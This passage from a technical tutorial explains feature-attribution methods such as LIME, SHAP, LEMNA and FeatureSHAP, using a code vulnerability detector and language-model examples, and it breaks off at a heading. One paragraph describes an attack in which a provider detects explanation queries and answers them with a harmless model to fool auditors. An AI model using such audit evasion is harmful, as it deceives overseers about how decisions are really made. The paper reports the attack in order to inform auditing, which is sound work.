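Occlusion has the opposite problem with redundant features, to which it assigns too little relevance. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe three men who share a profit of $1 for each question answered correctly by the highest scorer among them. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, so the profit is $5. Without the first man it would be $4, and without either of the others it would still be $5. Occlusion therefore gives (1, 0, 0) and leaves $4 unassigned. Similarly, if a detector raises an alarm whenever it finds either of two tokens, and a snippet contains both, occlusion gives each token zero because the other still triggers the alarm.

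### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Make copies of the input with randomly chosen features removed.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the target score.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
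4. Fit a linear model g(z) = b0 + b1·z1 + ... + bd·zd to the scores, where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises the weighted squared error, Σ weight(z)·(f(z) − g(z))².
5. Use the coefficients b1, ..., bd as the relevance values.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of features in the linear model, so that people can take in the result.

With only four snippets, we can use each of them once and leave out the random sampling. Let D² be the number of removed tokens, and write a for exp(−1/σ²), the weight of a snippet with one token removed. The empty snippet then has a weight of a², and the fit gives:

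b1 = 1 − 3a/(1 + a), b2 = 3 − 3a/(1 + a)

| Width σ | Weight with one token removed | Weight with both removed | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.95 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 2.19 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 1.69 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

As the width shrinks, the empty snippet's effect approaches zero and the values approach those from occlusion, (1, 3). With equal weights, the values are (−0.5, 1.5). The detector and the snippet are the same in every row, so the width alone determines whether the first token counts for or against "vulnerable".

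The width can also change a coefficient's sign with real text. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) plot the coefficient of the word "came" against the width, using a slightly different weight formula. The coefficient is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The software's default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that some widths can make a coefficient zero, as a width of 1.2 does here.

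No choice of weights makes a linear model fit all four snippets. With equal weights, the fit gives (1, 1) a score of 0.25 instead of 1, and the empty snippet −0.75 instead of 0. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits, which would alert users to such errors. But this measure can miss changes in the relevance values. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, rounded people's ages into bins before a fixed model received them, and found that LIME's coefficients changed while the quality of the fit stayed almost constant.

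LIME can still expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words LIME picked out included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

According to Mardaoui and Garreau, the standard version for text removes all copies of a chosen word together. A name that occurs ten times in a program would therefore get only one relevance value.

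### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the score is the payout. A feature's value is its average effect on the score over all subsets S of the other features:

r_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)]

In this formula, f(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

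The detector's two tokens can be added in two orders. Adding the first token first gives (−2, 3) and adding it last gives (1, 0), the same results as the two stepwise paths from the baseline. Averaging them gives the Shapley values (−0.5, 1.5), which sum to 1. For the three men, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only values to meet three conditions, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one value per feature that is present:

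- The values have the summation property.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature's effect stays the same or grows, whatever other features are present, its value doesn't fall.

They also asked 52 people to divide the profit among the three men, and the most common answer agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods they tested. This supports Shapley values as a fair way to share credit. However, these people knew how the profit was earned, while an analyst usually doesn't know how a network arrived at its score.

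The three conditions determine the values only once we have decided what "missing" means. So far, a missing token has simply been 0. A common alternative is to fill in missing features from a set of background examples and average the scores. Suppose that half of the background snippets contain both tokens and the other half contain neither:

- If we fill in each missing token without regard to the token that is present, the Shapley values are (−0.25, 0.75).
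- If we use only background snippets that match the token that is present, they are (0.25, 0.25), because each token now implies the other.

Both pairs add up to 0.5, which is the score of 1 minus the average background score of 0.5, but the sign of the first value differs. Sarpong and Commey call the two options the marginal and the conditional value function, and note that they are equal only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define their SHAP values with the conditional function, then usually assume independence to make the calculation feasible.

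Even with a definition settled, relevance can rarely be calculated exactly. With d features, each feature requires 2^(d−1) subsets (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). For 50 tokens, this is about 560 trillion subsets per token. The tokens share most of the scores, but scoring all 2^50 different subsets would still take about 36 years at a million predictions per second.

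### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, also by Lundberg and Lee, estimates all the Shapley values together from a sample of subsets. It uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME but replaces the distance-based weights. A copy with k of the d features present gets:

weight = (d − 1) / (C(d, k)·k·(d − k))

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the input with every feature missing, so the linear model must match both scores exactly, which gives the summation property.

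In the detector, these two constraints mean that b0 = 0 and b1 + b2 = 1. The other two snippets each get a weight of 1/2, so the fit minimises

½·(−2 − b1)² + ½·(0 − b2)²

which gives (−0.5, 1.5) again. LIME with equal weights gives the same values, but only because there are two features. If a detector scores 1 when it finds all three of three tokens and 0 otherwise, each token's Shapley value is 1/3, while an equally weighted fit gives each token 1/4.

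KernelSHAP's weights are also symmetric. For a 50-token snippet, KernelSHAP gives a copy with one token left the same weight as a copy with one token removed, whereas LIME gives the almost empty copy much less weight. KernelSHAP therefore depends heavily on the network's outputs for inputs that hardly resemble the original.

### LEMNA

LEMNA is a black-box method for security applications, and it changes the model that the software fits. A single linear model is a poor description of a network that behaves differently on the two sides of a boundary. LEMNA therefore fits a mixture of K linear models:

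f(x) ≈ π1·(β1·x + ε1) + ... + πK·(βK·x + εK)

β_k is the list of coefficients of the kth linear model, π_k is that model's weight in the mixture, and ε_k is random noise. The software starts with a guess, then assigns each altered copy to one of the linear models and refits the models, repeating both steps until the models stabilize. It then takes the coefficients of the linear model that best fits the network around the original input.

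LEMNA also favours similar coefficients for neighbouring features, on the grounds that tokens in a sequence often matter as a group. A constraint called the fused lasso limits the differences within each linear model:

|β_2 − β_1| + |β_3 − β_2| + ... + |β_d − β_(d−1)| ≤ S

Without this constraint, two linear models can fit the detector's four snippets exactly in several ways. The model that covers (1, 1) can have coefficients (1, 3), (−2, 3) or (1, 0), so the result may depend on the starting guess. With a single linear model and S = 0, both coefficients must be equal, and the best fit is (0.5, 0.5). The first token then counts towards "vulnerable" as much as the second, even though it lowers the score on its own.

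Warnecke and colleagues set S to 0.001 for VulDeePecker. The constraint covers the sum of all the differences, so the weights of any two of the 50 tokens in a linear model can differ by at most 0.001. They used the same setting for DAMD, a system that detects Android malware from bytecode. For one malicious app, with relevance values rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, LRP gave 14 instructions a relevance above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to inspect, while LEMNA gave 2,048, which is too many. For independent features, such as an app's permissions, they set S to 10,000, which makes the constraint very weak.

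### Different results from run to run

LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA rely on random samples, so a second run on the same input can give different values. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. Warnecke and colleagues ran six methods three times on the same inputs and measured the share of the top 10 features (top 50 for DAMD) that two runs had in common.

| System | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA | Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP |
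|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker (source code) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Drebin+ (Android apps) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Mimicus+ (PDF files) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1 |
| DAMD (Android bytecode) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

None of the black-box methods exceeded an overlap of 0.48. For VulDeePecker, the overlap is worse than it looks, because two random picks of 10 tokens from 50 would overlap by 0.2 on average. The near-zero overlaps for DAMD are unsurprising, since its inputs have up to 520,000 features and LIME and LEMNA tried only 500 altered copies of each input.

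The white-box methods score 1 because they perform the same calculation every time. This makes their values reproducible but not necessarily correct. Not every white-box method is deterministic, since SmoothGrad adds random noise.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients stabilise with enough samples. The number that guarantees this grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and exponentially as the neighbourhood narrows. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but a narrower neighbourhood still makes stable values harder to obtain.

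LIME was more stable than KernelSHAP on Drebin+, but the order can reverse with few features and many samples. When Patel explained predictions about 120 people from 12 features, using 1,500 subsets for KernelSHAP and 5,000 copies for LIME, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP.

Explanations also vary with the choice of background examples. Hwang and colleagues describe using SHAP twice to explain the same model's refusal of a loan to the same applicant. In one run, the three highest-ranked features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the other, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

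Their two largest data sets had only 8 and 10 features, few enough for KernelSHAP to try every subset. The variation between runs on these data sets must therefore come from the 100 background examples they drew anew for each run. Replacing these examples with a few cluster averages reduced the variation, but the resulting values could be far from those computed with the full training data.

Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but no more certain. Running the method several times and reporting how much the values vary is more informative, but it multiplies the computation. One experiment by Hwang and colleagues, which explained 9,000 predictions, took about 24 hours per run.

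### Empty explanations

Sometimes a method gives the same result on every run because it finds no relevant features. Warnecke and colleagues show a benign Android app for which SHAP gave every feature a relevance of zero. For the same app, gradients highlighted the touchscreen, a launcher setting and the permission to use the internet.

This happened because the altered copies almost always kept the original label. Suppose the two-token detector labels a snippet "vulnerable" only if its score is above 0. The snippet (1, 0) scores −2, and removing its token raises the score to 0. The detector labels both versions "safe", so a linear model fitted to the labels gives the token a weight of 0, whereas one fitted to the scores gives it −2. Fitting to scores helps only if they change noticeably, and a probability close to 0 or 1 may hardly change.

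Warnecke and colleagues found that a fit sometimes works if at least 5% of the altered copies get the opposite label. For Drebin+, 97% of the malicious apps reached that level, but only 31% of the benign ones did (their appendix gives 32.6% in one place and 24.2% in another). Removing the few features that make an app look malicious makes it look benign, but removing features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. The problem was much smaller for VulDeePecker, where at least 90% of the snippets in each class reached 5%.

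Warnecke and colleagues call a method "complete" if it gives a usable explanation for every input. Many other authors use "completeness" for the summation property. That is a different requirement, because even an all-zero vector satisfies it when the input and the baseline have the same score.

### When only the answers are available

Developers of a detector have its parameters and can use white-box methods. Customers of a remote prediction service usually lack the parameters, as do auditors and security testers who examine a proprietary system. For them, Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME, which did best among the three black-box methods in their experiments, including their removal tests.

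If a service answers enough queries, its users can train their own network to imitate it and then apply a white-box method to the copy. When Warnecke and colleagues did this with LRP, the top 10 features from the copies overlapped with those from the original network by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+. These overlaps are higher than those between the black-box methods and LRP on the original network, but a copy may still compute its answers differently from the original.

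The company being audited also controls the answers that auditors rely on. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the network with inputs that have features randomly removed. These inputs look unlike real data, so a dishonest provider can recognise them and answer them with a different, harmless model. The explanation then describes the harmless model, while the biased one makes the real decisions.

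## How is a relevance vector drawn over code and text?

A relevance vector for VulDeePecker has 10,000 entries, but the programmer checking the warning is looking at a few lines of C. To draw an overlay, software combines the entries into one value per token, finds each token's place in the source code and turns the values into colours. Each step involves choices, so two people can draw quite different overlays from the same relevance vector.

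### From C code to 50 tokens

An overlay can colour only the code that reaches the network, and VulDeePecker discards much of the program first. It starts from calls to library functions, because many vulnerabilities involve them. For each argument of a call, it extracts a slice, made up of the statements connected to that argument by the data they pass on or by the conditions that control them. These statements need not be adjacent in the file. Li and colleagues chose such a small unit so that a warning would also show roughly where the flaw is.

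One of the examples that Warnecke and colleagues give contains a simple buffer overflow. The program reserves space for 50 characters and later copies 100 characters into it. Three of the seven lines show what happens on the way to the network:

| Source code | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| `data = new wchar_t[50];` | `INT0 ] ;` |
| `wchar_t source[100];` | `wchar_t VAR0 [ INT0 ] ;` |
| `memmove(data, source, 100*sizeof(wchar_t));` | `memmove ( VAR0 , VAR1 , INT0 * sizeof ( wchar_t ) ) ;` |

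The software replaces the programmer's own names with placeholders such as VAR0 for a variable and FUN0 for a function. Numbers become INT0 and strings become STR0, while library functions such as `memmove` keep their names. The slice has 59 tokens, so the software drops the first nine to leave 50. This removes most of the line that reserves the memory.

Placeholder numbering restarts on every line in these examples, so VAR0 stands for `source` in the second row of the table and `data` in the third. Software that maps relevance back to the source code has to track each token's position, because the placeholder alone does not identify the variable.

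The network never received the nine missing tokens, so they have no relevance value. If the overlay leaves them uncoloured, they look like tokens with a relevance of zero. Showing them in grey or crossed-out text would avoid this confusion.

The placeholders cause a more serious misunderstanding. The code is flawed because 100 is greater than 50, but the network received both numbers as INT0. An analyst who sees the two sizes coloured in the original code may conclude that the detector compared them, which it could not have done. Warnecke and colleagues warn against this reading. They also found many semicolons, brackets and equality signs among the coloured tokens, and suspect that the detector had learned peculiarities of its training data. An overlay on the placeholders is harder to read than one on the source code, but it shows more accurately what the detector received.

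### One value per token

White-box methods give a relevance value to each of the 200 numbers in a token's embedding, and software has to reduce these to a single value. (Black-box methods that remove whole tokens produce one value per token from the start.) Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, with relevances of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. Three common reductions give different results:

| Reduction | Calculation | Result | Keeps the sign? |
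|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| Length (L2 norm) | √(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) | 0.51 | No |

If all three relevances had the opposite sign, the sum would be −0.2, but the other two results would stay the same. The choice of reduction can also change how tokens rank. A second token with relevances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0 has the same sum as the first, 0.2, but its sum of absolute values is a quarter as large.

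Summing is the natural choice for contributions. If the 10,000 values add up to the target score minus the baseline score, the 50 token values do too, because summing only groups the terms. The other reductions lose both the summation property and the sign.

The sum makes less sense for gradients. It measures the effect of raising every number in an embedding by the same small amount, and there is no reason to expect that to match a meaningful change of the token. The length of the gradient is easier to interpret, because it is the steepest rate at which the score can change as the embedding moves. It is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but it has no sign, so an overlay of gradient lengths needs only one colour.

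Image overlays involve the same choice, because each pixel has three colour channels. Saliency maps use the sum or the maximum of the absolute values, as *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* explains. For text, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) call the reduction a "fundamental but often overlooked step" in *Inseq*, which presents a software library for computing relevance in models that generate text. In their study of gender bias in translation, they used the vector's length for gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The last two methods can distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it, but taking the length removes that distinction. Warnecke and colleagues' overlays for VulDeePecker show both positive and negative tokens, so their reduction must have kept the sign.

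### From values to colours

A token's relevance can be any size, but colour intensity has a fixed range, so the values have to be scaled. The simplest way is to divide each one by the largest absolute value, which turns (−0.6, 0, 0.4) into (−1, 0, 0.67). Zero stays at zero, and the proportions between the values don't change.

Image software often rescales values to the range from 0 to 1 instead, by subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the distance between the smallest and the largest:

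(r − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

This turns (−0.6, 0, 0.4) into (0, 0.6, 1). The feature with no relevance gets a fairly strong colour, while the feature with the strongest relevance, −0.6, gets none. The formula also fails when every value is positive. It turns (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) into (0, 0.5, 1), so a feature with substantial relevance disappears from the overlay.

Dividing by the largest absolute value can let a single extreme value make the rest hard to see. The values (10, 0.5, −0.4, 0.2) become (1, 0.05, −0.04, 0.02), so the first token is coloured and the others look almost white. Clipping prevents this by replacing every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit. With a limit of 1, the values become (1, 0.5, −0.4, 0.2) and all four tokens are visible. But the first token now looks twice as relevant as the second when it is 20 times as relevant, so the legend should state the limit.

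How much of an overlay is coloured depends on the method as well as the scaling. Warnecke and colleagues scaled the relevance values to between −1 and 1 and measured how closely they cluster around zero. Their measure, the area under a curve, equals 1 minus the average absolute value. For VulDeePecker it was 0.84 with Integrated Gradients and 0.42 with LEMNA, which implies that the average token had about 16% of the full colour strength with Integrated Gradients and 58% with LEMNA. Sparse overlays are easier to inspect, but a method can score high either by finding a few relevant tokens or by producing a single outlier.

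Signed relevance values need one colour for positive values and another for negative values, with zero shown as white or transparent. Warnecke and colleagues use blue for tokens that count towards the prediction and orange for tokens that count against it. They chose these colours over the usual green and red to make the overlays easier for colour-blind people to read.

Blue marks evidence for the detector's prediction, so in a snippet labeled safe it marks evidence of safety. A reader who has learned to associate blue with danger will mistake this for evidence of vulnerability. Using "vulnerable" as the target score for every snippet avoids this.

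The baseline can change the colour too. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* uses a simulated example in which one feature has an average value of 2 and adds its value to the output. When that feature is 1.5, its contribution is 1.5 relative to a zero baseline but −0.5 relative to the average. An overlay would colour it blue with the zero baseline and orange with the average, and both would be correct. Different methods can also give the same VulDeePecker token opposite colours.

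Most software scales each overlay separately, so the strength of the colours can't be compared across overlays. For example, if one snippet has token values of 0.02 and −0.01 and another has 2 and −1, dividing each by its largest value gives (1, −0.5) for both, although the relevances in the second are 100 times as large. The strongest token in any snippet gets the full colour, even if nothing in the snippet had much effect on the score. Dividing both snippets by the same number makes them comparable, provided that both vectors come from the same method, with the same target score and the same kind of baseline. With 2 as the divisor, the first snippet becomes (0.01, −0.005) and is almost white. It also helps to print the target score and the baseline score next to the overlay, because the difference between them is the amount to be explained.

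### Words, lines and statements

A token is often too small a unit for a reader. Sarti and colleagues give the example of the word "Explanation", which a tokenizer may split into "Expl" and "anation". Inseq can merge the pieces into a word before it reduces the embedding values to a single number.

When a word is split into several tokens, its score can depend on whether we add the tokens' relevance vectors before or after taking their lengths. Suppose "Expl" has the relevances (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) and "anation" has (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1). If we add the vectors first, the values cancel and the word's score is 0. If we take each vector's length first and then add, the score is 1.02. If we sum each vector's entries instead of taking its length, the score is 0 in either order. In their translation study, Sarti and colleagues avoided merging by using only the first token of an occupation name that had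 several, which is simple but ignores any relevance the other tokens had.

Token relevances can also be summed over each line, but this favours long lines. The `memmove` line above has 14 tokens, so if each has a relevance of 0.05, the line gets 0.7. What remains of the line that reserves the memory has three tokens, so at 0.2 each it gets only 0.6. Averaging per token reverses the order, with 0.05 for the `memmove` line and 0.2 for the other. The sum is better for showing how much of the score a line accounts for, while the average shows where relevance is most concentrated.

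Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, group tokens before they compute any relevance. Their method, FeatureSHAP, is for language models that write code from a description or summarise existing code. It has three parts:

1. A splitter divides the input into features. For code, it uses a parser to separate the function's declaration and its main statements. For descriptions, it asks a language model to cut the text into meaningful segments, and checks that the segments add up to the original text.
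2. A modifier removes different combinations of features and sends what remains to the model.
3. A comparator measures how similar each new answer is to the original one. This similarity takes the place of a class score, and FeatureSHAP calculates Shapley values from it.

Grouping tokens into features first saves much computation. If 200 tokens form eight features, there are only 2^8 = 256 combinations to try instead of 2^200. The values also differ from those we'd get by adding up token values afterwards. When the detector scores 1 only if three tokens are all present, each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, so two of them add up to 2/3. If we treat those two as a single feature from the start, the detector depends on two features, and each gets 1/2. The relevance of a statement can therefore depend on how the splitter divided the rest of the program.

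FeatureSHAP's values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in each explanation, so its overlays use shades of a single colour. In one example, a model summarised a function that creates a computing instance and waits for the operation to finish. The function's declaration received 45.53% of the relevance, and a line that stores the operation's name received 0.00%. These percentages are easy to read, but they can't show that a part of the input worked against the answer. They are also scaled separately for each input, so 45% in one overlay may correspond to a much larger effect than 45% in another.

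Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by inserting irrelevant sentences into the input, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. They kept only the cases where the model's answer stayed exactly the same. Across four models and two tasks, the irrelevant sentence received between 0.010 and 0.049 of the relevance on average, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 when they assigned relevance at random. This is an easy test for a method based on removal, because they selected cases where removing the sentence from the full input doesn't change the answer.

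A second test used sentences or lines of code from other tasks in the same collection, which are harder to recognise as irrelevant. In this test, Vitale and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to guess the relevance of each part from the input and the answer, without querying the model being explained. FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant part a lower average relevance than GPT-5-mini did in five of eight comparisons and a higher one in three. If an informed guess does almost as well, the test is too easy to show that FeatureSHAP measures what the model relies on, though FeatureSHAP probably does so better than a guess.

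Thirty-seven people, most of them graduate students, rated six FeatureSHAP overlays. The median rating was 4 on a five-point scale, both for usefulness and for whether the strongest colours marked the most important parts. Nobody rated token overlays of the same examples, so the survey doesn't show that larger features are an improvement. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but missed the others.

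### From tokens to programming concepts

Tokens can also be grouped across programs. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) sort tokens into categories such as loops, conditionals and punctuation, and combine the results for thousands of predictions. Their framework, CodeQ, first looks for a small set of tokens that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. It starts with no context and repeatedly adds the token that most raises the probability of that prediction. Each token is either in the final set or not, so the relevance vector consists of ones and zeros.

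CodeQ then replaces each token with its category, so both pieces of a split name such as `readFile` count as parts of an identifier. The resulting table shows how often, or how strongly, one category influenced another. It no longer contains the tokens' positions, so it can't be drawn over a particular program.

Khati and colleagues applied this to a small code-completion model with 110 million parameters. The model has to cope with incomplete code for the method to work, so they first trained it further on code with many tokens missing. The explanations therefore describe this retrained version. They report two benefits of grouping:

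- The median probability for a single token was below 0.012, while the medians for most categories were about 0.06 to 0.07.
- Entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is, fell from between 18 and 21 bits for tokens to about 10 bits for categories.

They treat the fall in entropy as evidence that the categories capture real structure in the model's reasoning. But merging outcomes never increases entropy and almost always lowers it. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and sorting them into two pairs reduces it to 1 bit no matter which tokens we pair. A comparison with random categories of the same sizes would have tested their claim. The reported 10 bits is also puzzling, because the 30 categories they list could produce at most log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 bits.

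The study's main finding about the model is that it relies far more on shallow syntax than on program logic. When the prompt was a function's signature and part of its body, tokens from the "structural" category appeared in the selected sets about 69,100 times per run on average, and tokens from loops only 261 times. However, these are raw counts, and loop tokens may be rare in the explanations mainly because most code contains far fewer of them than structural tokens. The median probability was higher for loop tokens (0.092) than for structural tokens (0.064).

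In a user study, also with 37 participants, people marked the tokens they considered responsible for the model's output. Khati and colleagues compared these with CodeQ's choices by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for a second model that writes tests. The model may well use different tokens from the ones a programmer would, so a low overlap isn't evidence against CodeQ. The participants liked the categories better than the way CodeQ displays them: 78% found the explanations of code completion informative, but only 52% found the graphics easy to read.

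### When the model writes text

One relevance vector can explain a classifier's single answer, but a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token needs its own vector. Side by side, these vectors form a matrix with one column for each output token and one row for each input token. The tokens the model has already written also need rows, because they influence the tokens that follow.

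Sarti and colleagues show such a matrix for a mistranslation. A model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", in which "leraar" is a male teacher and "zijn" means "his". The values, multiplied by 100 here, are lengths of gradient times input, so none of them is negative:

| Input | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | baan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
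| teacher | 11 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| loses | 11 | 9 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| her | 15 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 7 |
| job | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 24 |
| De (already written) | | 23 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| leraar (already written) | | | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| verliest (already written) | | | | 18 | 8 |
| zijn (already written) | | | | | 26 |

The column for "zijn" shows how relevant each word was to the model's choice of the wrong pronoun. The English word "teacher" has a relevance of only 3, while "leraar", the model's translation of it, has 13. This suggests that the model first chose a male teacher and then made the pronoun agree. But "her" has the highest value in the column, 21, although it should have led to the right pronoun. The values have no sign, so we can't tell whether "her" counted for or against "zijn".

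Inseq displays the matrix as a grid of coloured cells and can add a row with the probability of each output token. A grid for five words fits on a screen, but a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 200 produce 100,000 cells for the prompt alone.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application intended to make these grids accessible to non-specialists. ELIA uses Inseq to compute the matrix and draws it as an interactive heatmap. A second language model, which can also process images, receives the heatmap and a summary of its highest values and writes a plain-language explanation. One of these explanations refers to the words "of" and "It" as "Gof" and "GIt", because the tokenizer marks a preceding space with a special letter that ELIA had not removed.

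ELIA also splits each written explanation into separate claims and checks them against the matrix. It confirmed 181 of 204 claims about the heatmaps, or 89%. It did not confirm the other 23, which is a reason to give readers access to the numbers. The confirmed claims aren't all equally reliable, because a program checks claims about values, but the language model that wrote the explanation judges the more interpretive ones.

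Eighteen computer science students tried the application and gave the heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. They still answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly, and even the novices averaged 95%. Eidt and Feldhus credit the written explanations with helping the less experienced students. But every student had these explanations, so the high scores could also be due to easy questions.

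### Relevance that passes through earlier text

People who use a language model usually want to know which parts of their prompt led to the answer. The obvious method, adding up the answer columns in each prompt row, ignores the text the model wrote in between. When a model works through a problem step by step, the final sentence may depend mostly on the previous steps, and only those steps depend directly on the prompt.

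Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that follows relevance back through the earlier text. It can start from the values of any relevance method, and Walker and Ewetz apply it to whole sentences to save computation. An invented example with three prompt sentences and two generated sentences shows how it works. Here, each row contains the relevances for one generated sentence:

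| Generated sentence | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | First generated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 | |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

CAGE first replaces negative values with zero and divides each row by its total. The first row becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the second becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.6). The second sentence thus owes 60% of its relevance to the first, and CAGE passes that share on to the prompt:

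- Prompt A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64
- Prompt B: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36
- Prompt C: 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0

The direct values rank B ahead of A, while CAGE ranks A well ahead of B. For longer answers, the same calculation has to cover every chain of sentences that leads back to the prompt. If A is the matrix of the rescaled values and I is the identity matrix, the total is

Y = A + A² + A³ + ... = A(I − A)⁻¹

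A² covers chains with one sentence in between, A³ covers those with two, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can only depend on earlier ones.

The rescaling gives prompt C a zero in the overlay, as if it had been irrelevant, although it counted strongly against the first generated sentence. Walker and Ewetz drop negative values because multiplying them along a chain makes the signs alternate and the totals unstable, and they found that keeping them gave worse results. Each row also adds up to 1, so the prompt always receives 100% of the relevance for a generated sentence. If the model supplied a fact from its training, CAGE still credits that fact to the prompt.

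To test the method, Walker and Ewetz inserted filler that read "Unrelated sentence." into maths problems. They then counted how many of the original sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the relevance. CAGE beat the direct values in 17 of 20 combinations of model and relevance method, with an average improvement of 40%. Its best score was 0.635, so more than a third of the original sentences still fell outside that range. The measure assumes that all the original sentences matter about equally, so it favours methods that spread relevance more evenly, which passing relevance through several steps tends to do.

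Their removal tests don't depend on this assumption. Walker and Ewetz deleted the prompt sentences in order of relevance and recorded how quickly the probability of the original answer fell. CAGE's order beat the direct order in all 80 comparisons reported in the main text, by an average of 11% for fact listing and multi-step questions and 16% for the maths problems. These results are better evidence that the earlier text carries relevance from the prompt to the answer, and that an overlay of direct values alone leaves some of it out.

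## What do people read into a coloured overlay?

An overlay can mislead its reader even if every number behind it is right. Suppose a detector relies on a semicolon, and the overlay colours that semicolon dark blue. A programmer who assumes that punctuation can't matter will ignore it and misunderstand the detector. If the relevance vector misdescribes the network, people can read the overlay correctly and still get a false idea of how the network works, and a better display won't fix that.

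### Random colours on online reviews

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied misreading on its own by leaving out the network. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English online reviews and gave each word a random shade of red. The participants believed that the shades showed how much each word had mattered to a model that judges sentiment. They rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7.

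Since the colours were random, they had no connection with a word's length or meaning. If long words get higher ratings than short words of the same shade, something other than the colour must have influenced the reader. To find such influences, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings, minus a few outliers:

perceived importance = f1(colour) + f2(word length) + f3(sentence length) + ... + participant effect + sentence effect

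Each f is a curve estimated from the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The participant effect accounts for people who give high ratings throughout. Further terms cover pairs of factors. Six thresholds (−1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22) divide the total into the seven ratings. For example, a total of 4 lies between 3.29 and 5.15, so it corresponds to a rating of 4.

Colour had by far the strongest effect, so the overlay did communicate most of what it was supposed to. But five other factors also shifted the ratings:

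- **Word length:** ratings rose up to about eight characters and then fell.
- **Sentence length:** words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Position in the study:** ratings kept rising over the 150 sentences.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings.
- **Colour rank:** a word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were darker.

The participants' comments help explain some of these effects. One counted four shades in a sentence and rated the third darkest word 3. Readers who judge colours this way will lose some of the benefit of scaling several overlays by the same number. Another participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would be important.

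That rating may reflect doubt about the overlay rather than a misreading of it. Participants were asked what they believed about the model, and random colours often look implausible. The study therefore can't fully separate people who misread a colour from people who read it correctly and didn't believe it. Either reaction can make someone dismiss a correct relevance value.

### German sentences and real relevance values

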